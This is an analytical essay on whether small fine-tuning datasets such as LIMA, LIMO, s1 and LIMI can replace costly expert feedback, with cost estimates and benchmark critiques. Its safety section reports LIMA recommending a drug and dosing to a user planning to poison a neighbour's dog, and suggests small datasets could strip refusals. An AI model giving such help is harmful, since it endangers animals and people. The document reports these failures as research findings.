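According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the length of task that AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The last increase was eightfold, or three doublings in 12 months. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how difficult it has become to measure whether the trend is continuing.

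Suppose that review time rises in proportion to task length, and that developers want feedback on tasks as long as their models can handle. After m months, a review that now takes t₀ hours will take:

t(m) = t₀ × 2^(m/4)

A one-off twentyfold saving is used up when 2^(m/4) reaches 20:

m = 4 × log₂ 20 ≈ 17 months

In the hypothetical agent budget, each of the expert's 100 reviews would then take 50 hours instead of 2.5, and the total would return to $750,000. A fivefold saving would last only about nine months. Neither estimate includes any rise in experts' rates.

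The contested assumption is that review time grows in proportion to task length. It might grow more slowly. If review time grows as task length raised to some power a, the saving lasts 1/a times as long as it would under proportional growth (a = 1). When a is 0.5, for example, a task four times as long takes only twice as long to review, and the saving lasts twice as long.

| Growth of review time each time task length doubles | Task length doubles every 4 months | Task length doubles every 7 months |
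|---|---|---|
| Doubles (a = 1) | 17 months | 30 months |
| Rises by 41% (a = 0.5) | 35 months | 61 months |
| Rises by 19% (a = 0.25) | 69 months | 121 months |

The measured grading times do not determine the value of a. In *GDPval*, review took about 27% as long as the task, but this is an average over tasks of half an hour to 100 hours, so it does not show whether the share falls as tasks get longer. The *PaperBench* figures, tens of hours to grade work that takes at least several days, give no sign of a falling share. However, *PaperBench* grading involves a different kind of judgment, with hundreds of criteria per paper, so the two studies cannot be combined to show how grading time changes with task length.

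The calculation also assumes that the number of judged runs stays the same. If training instead requires a fixed number of judged steps, a developer could judge fewer runs as they get longer, because each would supply more steps. Evidence from evaluation gives some reason to doubt that the number of runs can fall very far. According to Hugging Face, researchers can cut the computing needed for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agent benchmarks they can cut it only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This evidence is indirect because it concerns ranking models, not training them.

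The main reply to the 17-month estimate is that checking work can be much faster than doing it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In a separate post on how well agents can optimise code, METR estimates from interviews with two contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour. Checking an improvement means rerunning the training many times, at less than two minutes per run, and averaging the results to reduce noise. The check takes the same time whether the idea took an afternoon or a month, so a is close to zero.

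Even here, the best scores that agents recorded with the quick check during their runs overstated their progress. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final versions they produced. METR also thinks that only about 70% of the best models' contributions would meet the project maintainer's standards, and a person still has to make that judgment.

Other improvements are expensive to check because of computing rather than human time. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before a new pretraining method shows its effect on a frontier model. In that case, cheaper human feedback would not help, because the limit is the cost of computing.

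## Do a thousand examples align a model or mainly set its style?

The twentyfold saving matters little if a small curated dataset teaches a model only what a good answer looks like. Research on this question starts with LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 demonstrations. Its chat answers compared well with those of commercial products with far larger training sets. Later researchers found that LIMA's examples do little to improve a model's mathematics, but others found that about a thousand worked solutions can improve it a great deal if the pretrained model already knows enough mathematics and a strong AI system writes most of the solutions.

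### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMa, a pretrained Meta model, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks such as summarising.

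The researchers wanted varied prompts but responses in a single style, that of a helpful assistant. On Stack Exchange, a program could do most of the selection. It took the highest-rated questions, kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10, and dropped answers that were too short or too long, used the first person or referred to other answers. On Reddit, they had to choose by hand, because the most popular answers there are often jokes.

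The figure of 1,000 leaves out some human feedback, because votes on Stack Exchange are judgments of quality that the site's users had already made for free. A developer can use these votes for questions about cooking or programming, but would struggle to find them for structural engineering reports or day-long agent runs.

To test LIMA, Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers compare its responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. The workers picked the better response or marked neither as clearly better.

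| Compared with (April 2023 versions) | LIMA's response equal or preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |

These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response outright 57% of the time. The workers tended to prefer LIMA to the same pretrained model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and judged that 88% met the prompt's requirements and half were excellent. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 80% of the responses met the requirements.

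The test prompts were not entirely independent of the training set. A second group of the same researchers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the two groups gave them some shared assumptions. LIMA might do less well on prompts written by people outside the team.

To find out why so few examples worked, the team ran experiments on a smaller LLaMa model with 7 billion parameters. They trained each version on 2,000 examples, because training on 1,000 was less stable at this size, and had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange examples, which have varied prompts, also gave better results than wikiHow examples, which all have "how to" prompts, although the two sites differ in other ways too. Using 16 times as many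 examples left the grade about the same.

LIMA's training set contained only single exchanges, and in six of ten live conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the set and fine-tuned the pretrained model again. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Thirty examples cannot teach a model much about holding a conversation, so the pretrained model must already have had most of that ability.

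Zhou and colleagues report that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak response. They also write that the effort of making LIMA's training examples is "significant and difficult to scale up", though it is affordable at this size. If each of the 200 answers they wrote took an hour at $150 an hour, the total would be $30,000. The cost becomes a problem only if a developer needs a new thousand examples for every skill.

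### Cheaper ways to choose the examples

Zhou and colleagues' success led others to ask how much of the careful selection was necessary. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to build a small dataset. One was AlpaGasus, which uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade Alpaca's 52,000 examples and keeps only the best. Another, which needs no judgment, was to keep the 1,000 examples with the longest responses.

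The simple rule of choosing the longest examples did surprisingly well. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each dataset and had GPT-4 choose between the responses. The model trained on the longest examples won 46.3% of comparisons with the model trained on LIMA's examples, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest. It won 67.7% and lost 15.8% against a model trained on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo graded highest, and it won 72.4% against a model trained on all 52,000 examples.

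Even if GPT-4 favors long answers, length alone does not explain the result. Zhao and colleagues found that the model trained on the longest examples and the one trained on LIMA's set gave answers of about the same length, 225 and 212 tokens on average. But the longest examples lost their advantage with a larger model, Llama-2-13B, where LIMA's set won 44.3% of comparisons and the longest examples won 36.2%. LIMA's hand-written and hand-picked examples may therefore still help, though choosing the longest examples can work nearly as well at no cost.

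Alpaca's responses also came from an OpenAI model rather than from human writers. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *PiKa* by having GPT-4o write 30,000 difficult prompts in fields such as medicine and law, with several responses to each. A reward model then picked the best response. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3 8B on these examples and compared it with Meta's instruction-tuned version, which they say had more than 10 million training examples.

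On Arena-Hard, a test with 500 challenging user queries where a GPT model judges the responses, the PiKa model won 33.5% of its comparisons with an early GPT-4, and Meta's version won 24.5%. Meta's version did better on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, solving 71.7% to the PiKa model's 52.8%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of mathematics in their dataset, and they plan to add more. That explanation is reasonable, but 30,000 excellent general examples still did not bring out the mathematical ability that the same pretrained model showed after Meta's training.

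Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, which found that a model can easily learn to imitate a commercial chatbot's style without matching its factual accuracy. They therefore tested their own models on factual knowledge and reasoning, and the models did at least as well as those trained on LIMA's or AlpaGasus's examples. This shows that training on the longest examples did no harm compared with other small datasets, but not how much more the models could have learned from a larger set.

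### Accuracy keeps rising after the style has settled

To measure this, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned pretrained models on up to 10,000 examples. They tested the models on tasks with right answers or fixed requirements, including grade-school maths, coding and multi-step questions. They started with models that had no earlier fine-tuning because developers have probably already trained their fine-tuned versions on such tasks.

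Accuracy followed a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the score on the test, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The fitted curve gives these values:

| Maths examples | Accuracy on the fitted curve | Gain from the next 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.6 points |
| 7,500 | 62% | 0.1 points |

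The curve never flattens completely, but later examples add much less than earlier ones. Reaching 90% would take about 124,000 examples if the same curve held that far, which it may not. The effect also depends on the task. Ten times as many examples multiply the model's maths score by about 1.35 but its coding score by only 1.10.

A larger pretrained model can make up for missing examples. In a second set of fits, Llama-3 70B reaches about 53% on GSM8K after 100 examples, while the 8B model reaches only about 47% after 1,000. A developer that wants a model to be better at mathematics can pay for more examples or more pretraining, so the cost of examples limits the developer only if they give more improvement for the money.

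Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors, such as leaving out the marker before the final answer, had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore seems right about format, at least for these tasks, but Raghavendra and colleagues call it "at best, an over-simplification" because the models' reasoning continued to improve.

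In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from the task itself. They scored both models' answers for accuracy and, separately, had GPT-4o choose between them using the judging instructions from the LIMA paper.

| | LIMA's 1,000 examples | 1,000 examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
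| Grade-school maths, answers GPT-4o preferred | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions, correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions, answers GPT-4o preferred | 20% | 57% |

On maths, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to the task-trained model's, even though the LIMA-trained model was wrong 85% of the time. The LIMA-trained model had learned to answer in the fuller style of a chatbot, and the task-trained model in short lines of sub-questions and sums. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o's preference agreed with accuracy, but a developer who saw only the preferences could not tell whether they matched accuracy.

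These results weaken LIMA's original evidence, which consists mostly of preferences and helpfulness grades. If a judge rewards the style of a good answer, a dataset that teaches style will score well, and adding more examples will seem pointless once the model has learned that style. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied their data by 16, ChatGPT's grades plateaued, which may be partly because ChatGPT could not detect further improvement. People might have caught more errors than a model judge, especially in simple arithmetic. But when Zhou and colleagues compared the two on chat answers, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, almost as often as crowd workers agreed with one another (82%).

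LIMA's examples contain very little mathematics, so they unsurprisingly teach little of it. Raghavendra and colleagues add that one general dataset does not bring out every skill, even skills that need only knowledge from pretraining. The cost of demonstrations therefore depends on the number of skills. Suppose a developer wants its model to do 500 kinds of professional work, each kind needs its own 1,000 demonstrations, and each demonstration takes an expert an hour at $150. The total is $75 million, even though each dataset is small. If training on one skill carries over to others, the total is lower.

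Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, contrary to the strict version of the hypothesis, in which knowledge comes from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and trained the model on them. It then answered 37% of the multi-step questions that required the new facts. A copy trained on multi-step reasoning with older material before the news events answered 55%.

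### A hypothesis measured in kilobytes

Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis have an answer to the power law. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute comes from undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace these words with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that does a task well enough when it has access to the model:

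C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is a task, such as solving grade-school maths problems, and δ is the score to reach. θ stands for the model's weights, and P_θ is a program P that can use them. C is the length in bits of the shortest such program that scores at least δ on T.

Without a language model, a program that solved 90% of maths problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to process English, plan a solution and do the sums. With a strong model, a few lines that load it and give it a good prompt might be enough. In this form, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes C small for many difficult tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the score against the length of the program rather than fix a threshold for "small".

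Nobody can compute C exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs of different lengths and treat the best ones as upper bounds. A program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples with the code to train on them, or a small set of extra weights to add to the model. The prompts include URIAL (Lin et al., 2024), which leaves the pretrained model's weights unchanged and puts an explanation of the task and a few examples before the user's request. A program's length includes the script and everything stored in it, but not standard software libraries.

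Short programs substantially raised pretrained models' scores on math and translation. On the math benchmark GSM8K, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference. The best scores on following detailed instructions required a little over a megabyte.

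Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the hypothesis requires only that a short program can reach a high score. Performance can keep improving after a few examples, because some tasks may need a great deal of information for the last few points. The data from Vergara-Browne and colleagues have the same shape as the power law. Raising Olmo3's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and even their largest programs did not do much better.

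Both sides can therefore be right about the measurements, and the score a developer needs is what matters to it. A few hundred bytes are enough to reach 72% on grade-school problems, but none of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried with this pretrained model reached 95%.

They also used the measure to study what post-training, meaning all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, contributes. Before post-training, the small model SmolLM3 scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K, which took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, its best score was 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes barely improved the score.

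Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that pretraining makes a good score possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. They also note that the post-training data included the training sets of the maths and instruction tests, which may account for part of the effect. Either way, post-training contributed a lot, and the program is short because the developers had already done the earlier training.

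Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program, not the procedure that finds it, which in their experiments included training many versions with different settings on examples from an existing dataset. By their count, the whole GSM8K training set takes up about 3.75 megabytes, 25 times as much as the 151-kilobyte program. The program's small size may not lower the cost of human feedback, because a developer may well need to collect the large dataset to find the program.

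A short correction can also be expensive to find. If a model uses the wrong safety factor for one type of steel beam, the correction might take 50 bytes to write down, but an engineer might need two days to notice the mistake, trace it and check the correction. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of work cost $2,400, or $48 per byte. Conversely, a developer can generate gigabytes of synthetic examples without paying anyone to write them. The number of kilobytes is therefore evidence about what the pretrained model already contains, but only weak evidence about how many hours people spend finding out what to add.

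### A few hundred worked solutions in mathematics

The strongest case that small datasets can teach more than style comes from harder mathematics. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 817 problems with detailed solutions. The model's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high-school students, and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500, an easier set of competition problems.

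In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with 1,000 questions and the same starting model. Their model scored 50.0% on the AIME, and 56.7% when they extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

| Training data for a 32B model | Worked solutions | Who wrote the solutions | AIME 2024 |
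|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | People and several AI models | 57.1% |
| s1 | 1,000 | Google's Gemini Flash Thinking | 50.0%, or 56.7% with added thinking |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% |

The table combines results from two research groups, and its small differences mean little. The AIME has only 30 problems, so LIMO's lead over OpenThoughts is about two problems. The groups also report different scores for the same starting model, 16.5% from Ye and colleagues and 26.7% from Muennighoff and colleagues. The gain from training is large from either starting score.

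Careful selection mattered. Ye and colleagues had AI models attempt tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong models usually got wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues started with about 59,000 questions, removed those that smaller models could solve, and sampled 1,000 across 50 fields. When they instead chose 1,000 at random, or only for length or variety, AIME scores were about 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial gain over the carefully chosen 1,000.

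Recording which 817 problems to take from a pool of ten million needs only about 1.5 kilobytes, but finding them required several strong models to attempt a very large number of problems. Little of this was human labour, because a program could compare the models' answers with known solutions. A developer in a field without known answers would need people to check the models' work.

Both groups built on a model that its developer had already post-trained, so the 817 examples were not the only feedback it received. The quality of pretraining was also decisive. When Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same data, it scored 10.0% on the AIME. They attribute the gap to the newer model's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. A small dataset can bring out only the abilities that earlier training has given a model, which is consistent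 with the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The examples seem to teach the model how to work through problems more than they teach it facts. Muennighoff and colleagues judged only 53.6% of the solutions in their training set correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that their model learned to check its own statements and to spend more words on hard steps. In contrast, training on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, an existing collection that lacks this kind of checking, lowered the starting model's AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

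This blurs the line between style and ability. Writing out long solutions and checking each step is a style that a few hundred examples may be enough to teach, but it also makes the answers more accurate. LIMO and s1 show that some styles help much more than others. The skill also carried over to other subjects. LIMO's training set contained only mathematics, but the model scored 66.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48.0% for the starting model. If other skills spread as well as this one, the hypothetical $75 million budget for 500 kinds of work would be far too high.

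Whether the saving is real also depends on who wrote the solutions. In s1, Gemini wrote all of them. LIMO combines official solutions with others written by human experts and by models including DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers filtered them for correctness and quality. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 alone wrote solutions to 500 past AIME problems, and the model trained on them scored 51.5%. Its gain was about 86% of the gain from the full dataset, so a strong AI teacher can account for most of the improvement.

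This helps developers that want to catch up, because the teacher's solutions take almost no human time to produce. But the teacher itself needed extensive training. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 learned its reasoning through reinforcement learning on millions of samples and several stages of training. The small datasets pass on the result of that work without repeating it. The s1 model scored 56.7%, just below its teacher's 60.0%, but the model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 solutions did considerably better than the models trained on either small dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it.

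A developer whose model is already the strongest has no better model to copy. It has to get good examples from people, from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, or from the model's own best attempts. Using the model's attempts requires a way to tell which ones are good, such as the answer key in competition mathematics. LIMO and s1 therefore do not test the case where feedback is most expensive, in which only an expert can judge the result and no stronger model exists.

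### Small sets of safety examples

Nearly all of this evidence is about how useful models are. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe a model as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to it, so that readers do not confuse their subject with AI safety. Many people who worry about alignment care more about whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and keeps refusing them, than about whether it can do arithmetic.

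LIMA provides some direct evidence. In 13 of its 1,000 examples, the prompt is harmful to some degree and the response declines all or part of the request and explains why. When Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, it responded safely to 80%, including six of the ten with malicious intent.

LIMA failed mostly when the harmful intent was implicit. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and said they planned to slip something into its food, LIMA recommended a drug and described its side effects and how to give it. The model had apparently learned to decline requests that look like the ones in its examples, but it still answered harmful requests phrased as ordinary questions.

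These samples are too small to support a firm conclusion either way. The model gave 24 safe responses out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 92%. For the malicious prompts, it gave six out of ten, and the range is about 26% to 88%. Zhou and colleagues also give no figure for a model trained without the 13 examples. The pretrained model might have picked up some of its caution from the style of the other 987.

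Even at the top of that range, the failure rate would be too high for a public product. A small dataset might work for conversation but fall short on safety because a chatbot that answers well 88% of the time is useful, while one that helps with 20% of dangerous requests is unsafe. People who want a dangerous answer can also keep rewording the question until the model gives it.

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, safety training should also be easy to undo. Thirteen refusals would not remove what the model learned about drugs or weapons in pretraining, and another small dataset could bring the dangerous answers back. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to study this risk in open-weight models, by estimating how much shorter the program for a dangerous task becomes when it can use the released model. If the difference is small, releasing the weights does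 not make the task much easier.

They have not yet done this for any dangerous task, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether further training would remove LIMA's refusals. The prediction follows from the hypothesis, and the maths and translation results make it more plausible, since a few hundred bytes greatly changed those models' behaviour. But a refusal that developers have reinforced with many kinds of training could be harder to reverse than a failure to format maths answers.

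Developers also need human feedback to check a model's safety, whatever the size of the training set. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one sensitive prompt in 1,000, a developer needs to test about 3,000 varied prompts with no failures. If a person spends two minutes on each response, that takes 100 hours, or $3,000 at $30 an hour. Thirteen examples may be cheap to write, but checking whether they worked takes thousands of judgments. A developer can easily afford this for chat answers. If each test were an agent run that took an expert five hours to review, the same check would take 15,000 hours and cost $2.25 million at $150 an hour.

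## Do small datasets carry over to long agentic tasks?

LIMA's 1,000 examples and LIMO's 817 taught models to write better single answers. An agent that builds an application or runs a study also has to plan, use tools, notice its own errors and keep going for dozens of steps. A few dozen demonstrations could be enough if earlier training has given the model most of these skills. Researchers have reported large gains from fewer than 100 agent runs, but the gains depend heavily on the test, and collecting even a few runs can take a lot of human work.

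### LIMI's 78 runs

Xiao and colleagues assembled 78 tasks in software development and research. Sixty came from work that developers and researchers had done in practice, and many of the research tasks drew on the team's own papers. The other 18 came from pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. The team sampled 100 pull requests from each of 100 popular GitHub repositories and had GPT-5 turn them into task descriptions. Four doctoral students in computer science then checked the descriptions against the original changes. The team kept 18 of the several thousand usable tasks that resulted.

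Four doctoral students then worked through all 78 tasks with GPT-5 as the agent, giving it feedback and clarifications and repeating each task until an attempt succeeded. The recorded runs contain the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (requests to run a program, edit a file or search) and the results. The runs average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000.

The team fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on these runs and tested it on AgencyBench, a set of ten tasks such as building a chat program in C++ or answering questions about basketball players' careers. The benchmark's score averages three measures: the share of requirements met in the first response, the share of tasks finished within three rounds, and the rounds left unused. GLM-4.5's score rose from 45.1% to 73.5% after the training, and a smaller version's rose from 17.0% to 34.3%.

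For comparison, the team fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three existing sets of agent runs. The last column below is a plain average of the published scores on seven other measures of coding, tool use and scientific computing.

| GLM-4.5 fine-tuned on | Runs | AgencyBench | Average of seven other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 | 45.6 |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
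| AFM web tasks | 7,610 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| AFM code tasks | 10,000 | 47.8 | 38.0 |

LIMI's model scored 73.5 on AgencyBench, 25.7 points higher than the 47.8 scored by the model trained on 10,000 runs. The paper reports this as a 53.7% relative improvement.

### How much of the gain depends on the test

The comparison with 10,000 runs is weak evidence about the effect of quantity because the larger sets contain different kinds of tasks from LIMI's. According to a later paper that used the same data, the AFM code set consists of question-and-answer tasks about code. Two of the three rival sets lowered GLM-4.5's AgencyBench score. Testing whether more data helps would require comparing 78 runs with several hundred collected in the same way, but Xiao and colleagues trained on only one size of their own dataset.

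Ten tasks is also a small sample. If each task were scored only as pass or fail, a gap between 45% and 74% would arise by chance about one time in six. AgencyBench gives credit for subtasks, which makes the score steadier, but later subtasks often build on earlier ones, so their results are not independent.

The benchmark and the training data share authors, as all 15 people credited with AgencyBench also worked on the LIMI paper. The team collected its runs and tested the models in SII CLI, a command-line environment that several of the same people built. The training tasks drew on the team's papers about a dataset called DynToM and about finding datasets on request, and two of the ten test tasks cover the same subjects. The paper's example of a rich task, a browser version of the board game Gomoku, is also a test task, though the team may have chosen it only for convenience.

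None of this means that the team trained on the test. But a developer would want to know how the model does elsewhere, and the average of its seven other scores rose by only 3.5 points, compared with 28.4 on AgencyBench. The CC-Bench runs lowered GLM-4.5's AgencyBench score by almost 16 points but raised that average by 1.4.

Xiao and colleagues report that LIMI averages 57.2 outside AgencyBench, against 43.0 for GLM-4.5, but these figures include the AgencyBench results. Averaging AgencyBench's three measures with the other seven scores reproduces GLM-4.5's 43.0. The same calculation gives LIMI about 54.0, not 57.2.

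Without the command-line environment, LIMI averaged 50.0 on the seven scores and GLM-4.5 averaged 48.7. The paper compares LIMI's 50.0 with its 57.2 average with the environment and concludes that the environment adds 7.2 points, but only the 57.2 includes AgencyBench. On the seven scores alone, LIMI did about four points worse with the environment than without it.

GLM-4.5 had also already received substantial training after pretraining. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a model for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks whose tool calls succeed 90.6% of the time, and say its developers relied on large-scale data synthesis. LIMI's 78 runs therefore show how much a little further training can improve a model that can already work as an agent.

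### Learning the task or learning the tool names

A model trained and tested in one environment can learn the quirks of that environment instead of the skill. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing only the names of the actions an agent could take. Each name became a synonym or a meaningless symbol, while the description of what the action does stayed the same. An agent that understands its tools should perform almost as well with the new names.

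Agents fine-tuned on runs from the same environments often did much worse when the names were changed. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the 14-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0 with the original names, 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. The contrast was not absolute, since GPT-5 mini's score on WebShop also collapsed with symbols.

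Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned models themselves and compared them before and after training. Training raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 22.5 to 46.0 on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With the renamed actions, the trained model averaged 22.3 and the untrained one 26.0, so the gain disappeared. In other environments, the trained agents kept part of their advantage. Some agents kept using the old action names even though the prompt listed the new ones.

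These were different models and datasets from LIMI's, so the result does not show that LIMI learned only habits specific to SII CLI, but it is a reason to distrust a 28-point gain measured in the training environment. Renaming the tools in SII CLI and repeating AgencyBench would take little work and would show how much of the gain remains.

### Long tasks built from chains of pull requests

LIMI still needed people to work beside the agent on every task. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) removes most of that labour by using work that programmers have already done. Software features often develop through a series of pull requests, where one adds a function, the next extends it and a third fixes a bug. The researchers took 61,810 pull requests from nine large open-source projects and used the references between them to form chains of up to five.

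A language model wrote a task description for each pull request in a chain, explaining the purpose of the change but not how the programmers had made it. GLM-4.6, the successor to GLM-4.5, then worked through the chain in order. Its code carried over between stages, so an early mistake could cause problems later. At each stage, another copy of GLM-4.6 compared the agent's code with the change that the programmers had accepted and scored it from 0 to 1. The agent had up to three rounds of feedback to reach 0.8, and the researchers discarded runs that never did.

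The pull requests yielded 1,762 task descriptions and eventually 239 training runs, which average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls each. The only step the paper describes that clearly needed people was choosing the nine projects.

Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on the 239 runs raised its average score across six tests from 0.441 to 0.475:

| Test | GLM-4.6 | After 239 runs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 0.608 | 0.632 |
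| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 0.157 | 0.231 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.526 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 0.620 | 0.597 |
| SciCode (scientific computing problems) | 0.062 | 0.154 |

Toolathlon and SciCode account for about four-fifths of the total rise. The Toolathlon score rose 47% in relative terms, but that appears to be only eight more tasks solved out of 108, since the scores in this comparison are all multiples of 1/108. Smaller models gained little. Qwen3-32B, for example, rose from 0.280 to 0.292.

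The gains are smaller than LIMI's, but the evidence is better because the tests come from other groups and the team ran SWE-bench in a different agent program from the two it had used to collect its data. GLM-4.6 also learned from its own runs, so no stronger model had to supply the examples. LIMO and s1 left open how a developer with the strongest model could find good examples, and *daVinci-Agency* describes a way to do this where people have left a record of accepted work.

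The improvement depended on the filter. In a separate experiment on 1,181 task descriptions, GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 on five tests before training, 0.205 after training on all of its runs, and 0.421 after training on only the runs that passed the filter. Like the Stack Exchange votes behind LIMA, accepted pull requests are human feedback that the developer doesn't pay for.

### More runs or better runs

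In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) tried the same approach on other models. The team turned GitHub issues into tasks, had agents attempt them, and used a statistical model and then a language model to pick out the useful parts of each run. This produced 752 examples in Python, 391 in Java and 924 in ArkTS, a language for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. On the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the benefit was smaller for better starting models.

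| Model | Parameters | Before | After training on unfiltered successful runs | After training on filtered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 billion | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

Filtering helped every model, but the two largest gained only about two points. The benchmark's public leaderboard already listed MiniMax M2.5 at 75.8% with a higher reasoning setting, so raising that setting may improve the model as much as the 752 examples did.

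The results in ArkTS were quite different. GLM-4.7 produced apps that compiled on 42.8% of 168 tasks before training and 61.3% after it. The share of tasks where the app compiled and its screens matched the request, as judged by a model from screenshots, rose from 31.5% to 44.1%. Most of the original failures came from breaking rules that ArkTS adds to TypeScript, the language it is based on. Public ArkTS code is scarce, so pretraining had taught the model little about these rules, and 924 examples were enough to correct many of the errors. Small datasets can evidently fill a specific gap in a strong model's knowledge, but someone has to know where the gap is and have a way to check the work. The ArkTS compiler did much of the checking here.

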